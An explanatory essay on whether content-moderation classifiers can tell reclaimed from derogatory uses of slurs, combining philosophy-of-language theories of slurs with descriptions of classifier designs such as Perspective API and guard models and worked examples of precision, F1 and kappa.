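# Can harm classifiers tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones?

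## Slurs, reclaimed slurs and harm classifiers

A slur is a word that disparages people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a sexual orientation. Members of the group sometimes reclaim the word and use it among themselves, out of pride or affection or to defy people who use it against them. For example, a gay man might post "The [slur]s are out tonight" to his friends from the door of a bar, while a stranger across the street who wants to see them hurt posts the same sentence. Online platforms filter harmful posts with software, which receives the same five words in both cases. Can it treat the two posts differently if it also receives some context, such as information about the author? A mistake either deletes a greeting between friends, who belong to the group the filter is meant to protect, or leaves the abuse up.

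### Using a slur and mentioning one

Slurs denigrate people purely for belonging to a group, as Stojnić and Lepore write in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (2025), whereas an insult like "loser" can apply to anyone. Slurs can be derogatory without offending anyone who hears them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language*, a slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if none of them is there to take offence. An outsider who means well and says that he loves [slur]s, his favourite people on Earth, has still said something derogatory about them.

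Philosophers usually pair a slur with a neutral counterpart, a word for the same group without the contempt, such as "gay" for the f-word or "Black" for the n-word. Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, doubts that the pairs match this closely and argues that the two words only overlap in whom people take them to cover, because the stereotypes attached to them overlap. The pairing is still a useful test. If "gay men" replaces the slur in the sentence about the bar, the stranger's post loses much of its contempt and the friend's post loses its warmth.

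A derogatory use of a slur disparages the group it targets, or a person as a member of that group. A reclaimed use expresses pride, closeness or defiance, and typically comes from members of the targeted group, called the in-group. Everyone else is the out-group. Theorists disagree about whether the difference between the two uses comes from the word's meaning, the speaker's act or a social ban on the word.

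Someone who quotes or discusses a slur without applying it to anyone only mentions it, as a witness does in court when repeating what an attacker shouted. An indirect report such as "Eric said that a [slur] ran for president", with an unquoted slur for women, makes the speaker sound about as sexist as Eric, whereas a direct quotation attributes the word to him.

### "Queer" and the n-word

Robin Jeshion, a philosopher of language, distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the group turn the slur into an openly acceptable name for themselves, which outsiders may use too. In insular reclamation, members use the slur only among themselves, for closeness. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares Jeshion's account with the histories of two words.

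"Queer" is Jeshion's example of pride reclamation. Brontsema recounts in *A Queer Revolution* (2004) that AIDS activists in New York founded the group Queer Nation in 1990 and chose the name because "queer" was a common term of abuse. They wanted to be confrontational and never meant the word as a synonym for "gay". Outsiders began using it that way anyway, partly through the influence of television, and a university can now run a queer studies programme without the name being an insult.

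The n-word has a different history. According to the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, on whose account Jusińska draws, enslaved people in America developed their own sense of the word, tied to survival and to solidarity with others trying to survive. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, the word in this sense has no final "r". Young people in hip-hop spread it widely in the last decades of the twentieth century. Outsiders now recognise the friendly sense but still do not have permission to use it.

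Neither "queer" nor the n-word has a fully settled meaning. People still use "queer" as an insult, and Brontsema suspects that the campaign to reclaim it revived the insult among younger speakers who had half forgotten it. Many people who suffered under the word reject its reclamation, and many Black people reject every use of the n-word. The linguist Geneva Smitherman lists seven senses that the n-word has among Black speakers, one of them derogatory, so even knowing for certain that a post's author is Black would not settle how to label it.

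### Four designs of harm classifier

A harm classifier is any software that scores or labels a text as harmful. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how these classifiers developed from keyword filters to models trained on labelled examples, and then to language models that are given a written policy. The older designs are still in use.

**Word list.** A moderator enters the words to block, the software compares them with the characters of each post, and a match hides the post or holds it for review. The only criterion is whether a listed word is present, regardless of who is posting, which was one of the complaints about personal filters in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023). Both posts about the bar disappear, but a misspelled slur gets through. Moderators on the streaming site Twitch can still list words and phrases to restrict,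 alongside a machine-learning filter called AutoMod, which *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited. Individual users keep lists too. Some disabled participants in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) had added the r-word to their own filters. One of them found that a ready-made filter on Twitch hid words he did not think offensive, and another participant kept adding new variants to her list.

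A **trained classifier** learns from labelled examples instead of using the list. People follow written guidelines to mark a large number of posts as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits their labels. The finished model gives each new post a score. Because the model learns its rule from the labels, it also learns whatever the labellers misunderstood.

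Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. Perspective API, a free Google service that many studies of reclaimed slurs test, scores comments from 0 to 1. An add-on for comment sections, documented in The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, rejects anything above 0.8 unless the publisher changes the setting. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have often used 0.7. A comment that scores 0.75 would therefore count as toxic in those studies but pass the add-on's default filter. The score does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to the share of readers who would object to it.

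Perspective scores a short text without any information about the sender, the target or the conversation, so identical sentences get identical scores and no threshold can separate them. A designer can build a classifier that uses more information, such as identity cues. An identity cue is any sign that an author belongs to a group, for example profile text, a pronoun like "us" or a stated label.

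A **guard model** is a language model adapted to judge texts against a list or description of harms. Meta's Llama Guard takes a text and a list of harm categories and returns "safe" or "unsafe", as Neumann, Turk and colleagues explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026). Its third version has fourteen categories and also names the category a text falls under. The hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of traits such as race. Chance and Chang argue in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) that a reclaimed use within the group does neither, so a faithful application of the rule would allow it.

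Google's ShieldGemma uses policy wording that is less favorable to reclaimed slurs. The model takes a text and a written policy, and returns the probability that the text violates the policy. Its hate speech policy names racial slurs, though it permits positive references to a protected group. OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate score for each of its categories, including hate and harassment. Two guard models can therefore disagree about a reclaimed slur because their makers wrote different rules, even if each model follows its own rules correctly.

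**General language model with a written policy.** Instead of using a specialised model, a platform can give a general-purpose one its rules and a post, then ask for a verdict with reasons. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this policy-as-prompt. The platform can change a rule by editing a sentence, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. This approach overlaps with guard models, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that takes whatever policy a developer supplies.

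This approach is attractive for reclaimed slurs because the prompt can include the rule "members of the group may use the word among themselves" as it stands, along with the thread and the author's profile. But as Neumann and colleagues stress, written instructions do not reliably control what a model does. And if nothing in the prompt indicates who is speaking, the two posts are again the same five words, and the model cannot use the rule to tell them apart.

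Chat assistants face much the same problem when a user asks what a slur in a song means or wants a line of abusive dialogue translated. The assistant answers or declines instead of returning a verdict, but refusing a harmless request is the same kind of mistake as deleting a harmless post. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, gives separate yes-or-no answers on whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

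### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 posts contain the same slur, and that people from the group it targets judge 40 to be derogatory and 60 reclaimed. Suppose also that a classifier flags half of the posts.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reclaimed | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 20 reclaimed posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, harmless texts flagged as harmful. The 10 derogatory posts that it let through are false negatives. For the other measures one has to say which label counts as the positive one, meaning the label that the classifier is looking for. Take "derogatory". Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are derogatory, 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of derogatory posts that the classifier caught, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,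 which runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

If "reclaimed" is the positive label instead, precision becomes 40 out of 50, recall becomes 40 out of 60, and F1 rises to 0.73, although the classifier has not changed. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which label is positive.

F1 can mislead in a worse way. A word list containing this slur flags all 100 posts. With "derogatory" as the positive label, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.40, which gives an F1 of 0.57, not far below that of the classifier in the table. If 90 of the 100 posts were derogatory, the list's F1 would be 0.95. In both cases, the list does not distinguish reclaimed posts from derogatory ones at all. With "reclaimed" as the positive label, its F1 is 0 because it identifies no reclaimed posts.

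Agreement scores guard against this by discounting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels. In the table, the classifier and the human readers agree on 70 posts out of 100. A classifier that flagged half of the posts at random would agree with the readers on about 50. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

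kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, which is what the word list scores. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea but can handle more than two labellers and posts that some of them skipped, so researchers often use it to measure how far people agree with each other. The table above does not account for any disagreement between labellers.

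### Perspective API and its retirement

Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company, released Perspective in February 2017 and was then testing it with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Moderators at the New York Times were reading an average of 11,000 comments a day, yet the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explains that the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, and that it scored a new comment by its similarity to the ones they had called toxic.

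The New York Times later tripled the number of articles open to comments. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective, another 61 used it to grade language models, and 29 used it to filter their training text.

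Perspective scores comments for toxicity and, separately, for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, among others. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The people who labelled the training comments used a looser definition, under which rudeness alone could be enough. A reclaimed slur used as a greeting among friends drives nobody out of the conversation, so the published definition should not count it as toxic, but a labeller who found the word rude could still mark it as toxic.

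Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Two studies of slurs from different years may therefore have tested different models under the same name.

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's wish to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will still have a fixed record to compare with newer systems, but they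 will not be able to get scores for new text.

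## Deciding what to detect: theories about the word's meaning

Before anyone can label posts or train a classifier on them, someone has to decide how a derogatory use of a slur differs from a reclaimed one. Many philosophers of language look for the difference in the word's meaning. They disagree about what the contempt in a slur consists of and what happens to that contempt when members of the targeted group reclaim the word.

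The sentence "I wish I had another [slur] coworker" is a useful test for theories of what a slur means. Suppose a gay man posts it with the f-slur one day and a straight man posts the same sentence the next. The sentence is friendly on the surface, since both men say they want another such coworker, so any contempt has to come from the slur.

### A claim or a feeling inside the word

Christopher Hom argued in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets* (2008) that a slur makes a claim about people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula for its content:

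ought to be subject to p₁ + … + pₙ because of being d₁ + … + dₙ, all because of being N

N is the neutral counterpart, here "gay". The d's are bad qualities that a bigoted ideology ascribes to the group, and the p's are the ways bigots think its members should be treated. For the f-word, the formula might read "ought to be barred from teaching and shut out of family life, because of being weak and corrupting, all because of being gay".

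A speaker need not have any of this in mind. Hom relies on Hilary Putnam's idea that a community can fix what a word means without each speaker knowing it. For example, people can talk competently about elms and beeches even if they cannot tell the trees apart. Hom thinks racist or homophobic institutions similarly fix the content of a slur, whatever the person using it believes. On this view, despite his good intentions, the straight man is wishing for another colleague who deserves mistreatment for being gay.

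The gay man's post is harder for this theory to explain. Hom and Robert May later concluded that a slur is true of nobody, because nobody deserves such treatment for belonging to a group. But if the gay man's word has the same content, his wish can never come true, although a new gay colleague would plainly fulfil it. In 2008 Hom wrote that reclamation changes a slur's meaning for use within the group, which would avoid the problem. He has since offered an explanation that doesn't require a change of meaning.

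Expressive theorists think that a slur conveys a feeling. Hedger, in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, defends the purest version, on which slurs express contempt and describe nothing. This would explain why someone might refuse to agree with a sentence containing a slur but accept the same sentence with the neutral word. But it explains the test sentence poorly, because if the f-word describes nothing, the straight man is wishing for another coworker of no particular kind. Slurs also seem to classify people, since a bigot who calls an Italian by a slur for Hispanic people both insults him and makes a factual mistake.

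Robin Jeshion's 2013 version keeps the description. According to the summary in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs* (Ritchie, 2017), a slur picks out the same people as its neutral counterpart, expresses contempt for them because they belong to the group, and signals that membership identifies what they are. On this account, the straight man's sentence means that he wishes he had another gay coworker, and it also expresses contempt for gay people. His friendly wish cannot cancel the contempt, because the contempt is not part of what he wishes for.

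Jeshion thinks stereotypes are not part of a slur's meaning, because people can insult the French with a slur without knowing any stereotypes about them. Valtonen (2025) disagrees in *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs*, replying that people often use words they only partly understand. For example, someone who does not know the rules of chess can still say correctly that two friends are playing it in the park. This is a good reply, but the dispute matters less for a filter than for philosophy, because on both views the word itself expresses contempt. A post can therefore be derogatory even if it contains no other hostile words.

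A slur can also hurt people in ways that its meaning does not explain. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, lists several: the word can bring stereotypes to a hearer's mind, add to the effects of past oppression, or break a ban on its use that the hearer cares about. A gay reader who once had the f-word shouted at him may flinch at the gay man's post even if it expresses no contempt. "Is this offensive?" and "Is this derogatory?" are different questions, so a classifier trained on answers to the first may not learn to answer the second.

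### A second sense

In *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), Jeshion argues that reclamation gives a slur a second sense, often while the first survives. Valtonen describes the change on expressive theories as a switch of polarity, from "boo" to "hooray". Jusińska sets out the four stages through which Jeshion thinks the word passes:

1. Settled conventions govern the slur's meaning and use.
2. Some speakers break those conventions by using the word in a new way, sometimes in order to change it.
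3. Other speakers imitate them and the new use spreads. The imitators need not share the political aims of the first group.
4. New conventions govern the word, either beside the old ones or in place of them.

The two kinds of reclamation already differ at the second stage. In pride reclamation, speakers use the slur sincerely and show their pride openly, either in what they say about themselves or by being visible where others expect them to hide. Insular reclamation begins closer to mock insults between friends, with speakers using the word ironically to ridicule the contempt it expresses. With repetition, this ironic use becomes a convention, and speakers use the word simply to signal closeness.

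A classifier that sees only text can learn from the wording of an open statement of pride, but irony between friends may leave no such clues. At the second stage of reclamation, there is no convention to learn yet and there are few examples, so a classifier trained on posts from that time will tend to treat the new use as an insult.

On Jeshion's account, the gay man can use the slur in either its reclaimed or its derogatory sense. He probably means that he would like another gay colleague, but he could also be sneering at a colleague he finds embarrassing. Whether the straight man can use the reclaimed sense depends on the slur. He can say "I wish I had another queer coworker" without contempt, but he can't do the same with a slur that the group reserves for its own members. A classifier therefore cannot apply one rule about outsiders to every reclaimed slur.

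Some experimental evidence suggests that reclamation changes how people perceive a slur. Ritchie cites a 2013 study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, who found that people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, and that the word then seemed less negative. But as Valtonen points out, this result supports any theory that explains why self-labelling works, including theories in which the slur has no second sense.

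In *A Rich-Lexicon Theory of Slurs and Their Uses*, Zeman objects to treating the two senses as unrelated, like the two senses of "bank". Unlike speakers who use "bank" in one sense, people who reclaim a slur for political ends often want to drive out the other meaning, and part of the power of doing so comes from using the same word. This is a good argument against unrelated senses, but it doesn't count against Jeshion's view that the senses are related, like the container and contents senses of "bottle".

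Zeman proposes that a slur has one rich meaning with several dimensions, including the group's origin and an evaluation of its members. Context makes some of these dimensions more prominent than others. The evaluation is prominent in both derogatory and reclaimed uses, but it is negative in the former and positive in the latter. It can also recede into the background, so that the speaker merely says which group someone belongs to.

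The evidence for this third use is a 2009 Romanian government survey that asked Roma respondents how they usually refer to themselves and other Roma. 66% gave a word that is widely used as a slur against them, and 30% gave "rrom", the name that activists prefer. Zeman doubts that people answering an official questionnaire were expressing camaraderie, and finds it implausible that so many were insulting themselves. The survey didn't record what they felt when using the word, so some may have absorbed the contempt, as one Roma activist believes, but many probably use it just as a description. A Roma man who posts that he wishes for another [slur] coworker may simply mean "another Roma coworker", and a classifier whose only labels are "derogatory" and "reclaimed" would then have no correct label for his post.

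### Why can't outsiders choose the friendly sense?

If the f-word has a friendly sense as well as a hostile one, a straight man should be able to choose the friendly one, just as anyone can use "duck" for the bird or for the movement. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore raised this objection in *Slurring Words* (2013), asking "why can't a speaker opt to use a slur non-offensively?" They explain the restriction by a social ban on the word. Anyone who thinks the word has two senses has to add a rule about who can use the friendly one.

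Ritchie builds the rule into the friendly sense itself, which she models on the word "we". Because "we" has to include the speaker, a woman can use the sentence "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" to say that women are less likely to contract it, but a man cannot.

Ritchie's main example is the b-word. A sentence like "I'm going out with my [slur]s tonight" says that the speaker is going out with her women friends, and on top of that it can convey either of two things:

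- **Derogatory:** they are despicable for being women.
- **Reclaimed:** we women are laudable for being women.

"We women" carries two presuppositions, or conditions that must hold for the phrase to be used properly. The group has to consist of women, and the speaker has to belong to it. If a man tries to use the reclaimed sense, the second condition fails, and hearers are likely to interpret the word in its derogatory sense instead. Ritchie uses "we women" rather than "I" because a woman who thinks little of herself can still use the reclaimed word to praise women in general.

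On this theory, the gay man who posts the test sentence conveys that he would like another gay coworker and that "we gay men" are admirable. The straight man can't convey this with the same words because only the contemptuous sense is available to him, however kind he is.

This reply answers the objection more directly than any other, but the support for it is uneven. Ritchie also cites a study of Japanese schoolchildren in which unpopular boys were often bullied for calling themselves "ore", a masculine word for "I". These boys still succeeded in referring to themselves, so the bullying does not show that the word's meaning was unavailable to them. It looks like punishment for breaking a rule about who may use the word.

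Exceptions are a further difficulty for Ritchie's theory. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy thinks that in some close relationships a white person may properly use the n-word with a Black friend. Ritchie suggests that the white speaker might count as a member of the group for that conversation, or that he does literally slur the group but gives no offence because everyone present knows what he means. The first suggestion stretches the idea of membership a long way. If the second is right, shared knowledge might be enough to explain the lack of offence without a hidden "we". Zeman calls the proposal ad hoc. Ritchie also sets "queer" aside because outsiders can already use its positive sense, which means that if that sense once contained a "we", it must have lost it.

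Jeshion and the philosopher Bianca Cepollaro reply to the objection that slurs are not unusual, since languages also restrict who may use other words, such as honorifics, which mark respect. Jeshion attributes the restriction to the history of the word. Pride reclamation tacitly authorises outsiders to join in because it happens in public, whereas the closeness in insular reclamation depends on shared discrimination, which an outsider has not faced. Valtonen adds that the group has the authority to grant or refuse access to the friendly sense, which easily explains the case of Kennedy's white friend. Zeman agrees that social and moral reasons of this kind would be enough, and sees no need for a theory of meaning to supply them.

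These replies rescue the two-sense view, but they explain why outsiders are not permitted to use the friendly sense, whereas Anderson and Lepore asked why outsiders are unable to. On this view, the kind straight man does mean something friendly but breaks a rule by saying it. That seems a fair description of a clumsy ally among colleagues who know him. It fits less well online, where readers know nothing about him and will probably take the word as contempt. Stojnić and Lepore argue further in their book *Inflammatory Language* (2025) that an outsider can hardly ever remove the doubt about his attitude, however favourable the context.

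Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, explains reclaimed uses without giving the slur a second sense, which he worries would make reclamation empty. On his view, the slur keeps its bigoted content, and a member of the targeted group who applies it to herself and her friends is protesting the ideology behind it. Hearers first consider whether she hates herself or is making a bad joke. If neither fits, they look for another purpose and conclude that she is protesting.

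When an outsider uses the word, that explanation is much less likely, because bigotry is common. Hom adds that people often use deniable language to trigger a slur's offensive content, which he calls linguistic ventriloquism, and that hearers have good reason to suspect it. He also thinks the barrier to outsiders is lower than his critics suppose. He has heard that some Latino speakers use the reclaimed n-word with Black Americans without causing trouble, because they commonly face similar bigotry. This is only an anecdote, but his explanation, unlike Ritchie's "we", predicts that outsiders will be excluded to different degrees.

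Hom's account is least convincing for everyday greetings. Two friends who have used the word with each other for years do not have to infer that a protest is going on. The later stages of Jeshion's account describe them better, since by then a convention has replaced the inference. Jusińska combines the two kinds of explanation, arguing that speakers' use of the word starts the change and a new sense results. That seems the most plausible position for slurs with a long history of reclamation. Others still avoid a second sense, including Pavone, who treats slurs as a kind of warning.

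### What the classifier would have to work out

If a reclaimed slur has two senses, a classifier must work out from context which one the speaker intends, a familiar task called word-sense disambiguation. A program that finds "river" near "bank" can usually tell which kind of bank is meant. Ritchie expects the usual clues to help with slurs too: the speaker's tone, the topic, and the relationship between the people talking. Text often shows the topic, sometimes the relationship, and rarely the tone.

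The test sentence alone is too short to show which sense is meant. If the next sentence is "It gets lonely being the only one at the Christmas party", the friendly sense becomes much more likely, because the addition suggests that the author is gay. So even a classifier built to tell senses apart may end up relying on signs of who is speaking.

If Ritchie is right, the speaker's identity helps determine whether the word is derogatory, so the text alone can't settle it, just as the sentence "We won last night" can't tell a reader which team won. Suppose that 100 people post only the test sentence, and that 70 are gay men who mean it warmly and 30 are straight men. On Ritchie's account, the 30 straight men's posts are derogatory. A classifier without information about the authors gives identical texts the same label, so it makes at least 30 mistakes, and neither a larger model nor more training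 data can reduce that number. Information about which authors are gay would eliminate all 30.

It would not always be enough, however. If ten of the gay men were sneering at a colleague, a classifier that allowed every gay author's posts would miss those ten. None of these theories implies that a use is friendly just because the speaker belongs to the group. A straight man might also claim in his profile to be gay. On Ritchie's account he still cannot use the reclaimed sense, but a classifier that relies on the profile will treat him as if he could.

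The theories disagree most about well-meaning outsiders. Suppose 20 of the 30 straight men sincerely meant to be friendly. If the word has two senses and a social rule limits who may use the second, those 20 posts are friendly in meaning but unauthorised. A classifier that perfectly distinguished the two senses would let them through, and the platform would have to decide separately whether to enforce the group's rule. For Ritchie, the posts are derogatory, or at best failed attempts at something else. If Hom is right, all 100 posts have the same bigoted content, so the classifier would have to work out what each author was doing with that content.

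## Deciding what to detect: theories about the speaker's act or a ban on the word

If the f-word means the same thing whoever posts "I wish I had another [slur] coworker", the difference between the gay man's post and the straight man's must lie outside the word's meaning. Some philosophers look for it in what each man does by using the word. Their theories are called pragmatic, because pragmatics studies how speakers communicate more than their words mean. Other philosophers think society has banned the word but exempts some speakers.

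### Echoing the insult

Claudia Bianchi proposed in *Slurs and Appropriation* (2014) that when members of a targeted group use a slur among themselves, they echo the insult while distancing themselves from it. The idea comes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of irony. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a forecast, or a hope, and shows her listeners that she finds it ridiculous. In the same way, a gay man who uses a slur for his colleague repeats what a homophobe would say and makes it obvious that he rejects the contempt. On this account, the word has to keep its hostile meaning because that meaning is what he mocks.

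Treating the post as an echo works well if the gay man's manager complained last week about hiring "another [slur]" and the man's friends know about it. Without that remark, the post could still echo homophobes in general, but then almost any use of a slur could count as an echo of someone.

The people who reclaimed "queer" did describe their use of it as ironic. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation*, quotes a flyer that Queer Nation's founders handed out in 1990, which calls the word "a sly and ironic weapon" to steal from homophobes. But she also gives examples from Randall Kennedy that are hard to hear as ironic. In one, a Black speaker calls James Brown a "straight-up [slur]" to praise him for being true to himself. Like Hom's protest theory, echoing is a better explanation of how reclamation begins than of everyday greetings between old friends.

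It also leaves the position of outsiders unclear, since a straight man, too, can mock a homophobe by repeating his words. Anderson and Lepore, in *Slurring Words* (2013), consider a similar explanation, in which hearers realise that people are unlikely to insult their own group and so look for a friendlier message. They see no reason why an outsider could not convey that message as well. Among strangers, doubts about an outsider's attitude may obscure the message, but less so when everyone can tell whom he is echoing.

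Anderson and Lepore describe a case of this kind. After the comedian Michael Richards shouted racial slurs at a Los Angeles comedy club, another comedian, Andy Dick, used the n-word on stage to comment on the outburst. The joke stunned the audience, and nobody laughed. Their reaction suggests that an outsider needs more than a recognisable target for his mockery, though it may just have been a bad joke.

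A classifier could sometimes find an echo in text, for example when the manager's remark is in the same thread and the classifier reads the whole thread. If it receives only the coworker sentence, nothing indicates that the joke depends on an earlier remark.

### Assigning a role

Mihaela Popa-Wyatt and Jeremy Wyatt argued in 2018 that a speaker who uses a slur takes a dominant role in the conversation and gives the target a subordinate one, which lasts for the conversation and often affects the target's standing afterwards. Like a marriage ceremony or a court sentence, this act succeeds only if certain conditions are met. There must be a plausible imbalance of power between speaker and target, and the slur must match the target's group. When one gay man uses the f-word for another, there is usually no such imbalance, so the act fails.

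A misfire stops the word from putting anyone down but does not make it friendly, so Popa-Wyatt adds a second step. Members of the group repeatedly use the word where the old act misfires, which weakens the old convention and creates a rival act that assigns them a powerful role. No one can do this alone, because the power comes from people standing together, as they did when they chanted "We're here, we're queer, get used to it".

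On this theory, the gay man who wishes for another [slur] coworker offers the newcomer a place beside him. He doesn't have to be ironic, so the theory fits ordinary affection better than the echo theory does. The straight man may be just as fond of his future colleague, but when an outsider uses the word, it easily evokes the role of oppressor. Popa-Wyatt thinks this is why many friendly uses by outsiders backfire.

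The theory also allows for abuse within the group. Popa-Wyatt cites a 2013 Guardian report about a Black woman who won a civil case against a Black manager who had used the n-word. If a manager's rank can create the imbalance of power, then a gay manager who posts the coworker sentence about his own staff might still be putting them down. It is unclear whether rank counts, since the theory was built around the power of one social group over another.

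To explain why people reclaim a slur while bigots go on using it, Popa-Wyatt describes a simple game. An oppressor chooses whether to use the slur, and a target chooses whether to apply it proudly to himself. The numbers are changes in power, with the oppressor's first:

| | Target labels himself | Target does not |
|---|---|---|
| Oppressor uses the slur | −1, +1 or 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Oppressor does not | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

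In both rows, the target does better by labelling himself with the slur. If the oppressor uses the slur, the target gets at least 0 instead of −1, and if the oppressor does not, the target gets +1 instead of 0. But Popa-Wyatt chose these numbers to fit the theory rather than measuring them. Many members of targeted groups think that labelling themselves with the slur reinforces the stigma. If the payoffs included that harm, silence could become the better choice.

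The top left cell covers cases where both sides use the word. In one of her examples, a guest at an event says "At least there's no queers here", and a gay man replies "I'm here, I'm queer, get used to it". A classifier that scores comments one at a time receives two short texts containing the same word. The reply contains an identity cue, "I'm queer", and the thread shows that it answers an insult, so the text contains most of the information needed. The coworker sentence has no identity cue and no thread showing that it answers an insult.

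### Choosing one word over another

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* (2017), starts from the fact that speakers usually have an alternative to a slur. Someone who knows two names for a colleague and always picks the one the colleague hates tells people something about his attitude, even though both names refer to the same person. The straight man could have written "gay coworker", so by choosing the f-word he signals contempt, or at least that he doesn't mind if people think he feels it. Popa-Wyatt's *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (2020) summarises a related theory by Geoffrey Nunberg, in which the speaker signals affiliation with a bigoted group.

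The gay man makes the same choice, but gay men typically make it for other reasons. Suppose that nine in ten straight men who prefer the f-word to "gay" feel contempt, and one in ten gay men who prefer it do. If 70 gay men and 30 straight men post the coworker sentence, 7 of the gay men and 27 of the straight men are contemptuous. A reader who knows nothing about an author should put the chance of contempt at 34%. Knowing that he is gay lowers it to 10%, and knowing that he is straight raises it to 90%. This is the easiest pragmatic theory to turn into a classifier, because it treats the author's identity as inconclusive evidence that changes the probability of contempt.

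Theories based on the speaker's choice of a slur over a neutral alternative are weaker when the speaker had no real choice. Falbo argues in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said* that such theories overstate the importance of the neutral alternative. Anderson and Lepore imagine a speaker who knows no word for a group except the slur and uses it to compliment the group's members, which would still offend people.

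Real speakers can be ignorant in a similar way. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (2025), the philosopher Louise Antony recalls a neighbour who used a verb for hard bargaining, formed from the word "Jew", while telling her and her Jewish husband about a property deal. She could see from his face that he connected the verb with Jews only as he spoke, and they believed his apology. At a summer camp where she worked, white eight-year-olds shouted the n-word at her when they were angry, although she is white too. They had apparently taken it for an all-purpose insult.

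A defender of the signalling theory can reply that hearers go by what most speakers know, so even an ignorant speaker sends the signal by accident. That seems right, and a classifier would have to work the same way, since it cannot check what an author knew. It is harder to answer Antony's other criticism, that any choice of words reveals something about a speaker, so signalling alone does not explain what is special about slurs.

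Any theory on which hearers infer the speaker's attitude faces a further problem. Speakers can normally cancel an inference by denying it, but Stojnić and Lepore point out that adding "I have nothing but respect for them" does not remove a slur's offense. Jeshion compares such additions to what Jennifer Saul calls figleaves, remarks like "Anyway, I love Black people!" that give prejudice thin cover. Speakers would therefore find it easy to fool a classifier that counts warm words as evidence of a friendly use.

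### Close outsiders

If the speaker's act matters more than the word's meaning, an outsider might sometimes be able to perform the friendly act. Bianca Cepollaro and Dan López de Sa argue that reclamation is open to some outsiders who are close to the group. The straight man might, for example, have worked in a gay bar for years, with gay colleagues who use the f-word with him and expect him to use it back. They know what he thinks of them, so they can recognise his mockery of homophobes, and his choice of the word no longer suggests contempt. The roles are less clear, because he still belongs to the more powerful group, but his friends may find the idea of him as an oppressor absurd.

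Popa-Wyatt accepts that outsiders who are very close friends may use a reclaimed slur in banter, but only once the group has established the friendly use. Outsiders lack the standing to start reclaiming a word on the group's behalf. Anderson and Lepore similarly allow that a group may let selected outsiders use the slur, and mention the white writer Carl Van Vechten, who used the n-word in letters to his friend Langston Hughes.

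They contrast with Paul Dawson, a white teacher in Kentucky who used the n-word without its final "r" to show camaraderie with his Black students. He received the longest suspension in his school system's history. Dawson and Van Vechten may both have meant well, but Dawson's friendly intention did not give him a friend's standing with his students.

So the author's group is not always the right thing for a classifier to check. A long exchange of messages might show that two people have used the word with each other for years, which their profiles would not show. Public posts are harder to classify, because the straight man's colleagues may have given him permission to use the word while the strangers who read his post have not.

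### A ban with exemptions

Anderson and Lepore argue that a slur picks out the same people as its neutral counterpart and conveys nothing more. On their theory, called prohibitionism, a slur offends people because using it breaks a ban they care about. The gay man and the straight man therefore express the same wish for a gay coworker, but only the straight man breaks the ban.

Their main evidence is that slurs offend even in sentences where an insulting meaning should have no effect:

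- **Denial.** "Binyamin is not a [slur]" is about as offensive as the claim that he is one.
- **The past.** "I used to think [slur]s were bad" offends people now, although the speaker has given up the opinion.
- **Quotation.** The word "bachelor" has eight letters and the phrase "unmarried man" does not, although they mean the same, so quotation marks normally make meaning irrelevant. Yet newsreaders say "the n-word" even when it is obvious that they are quoting.

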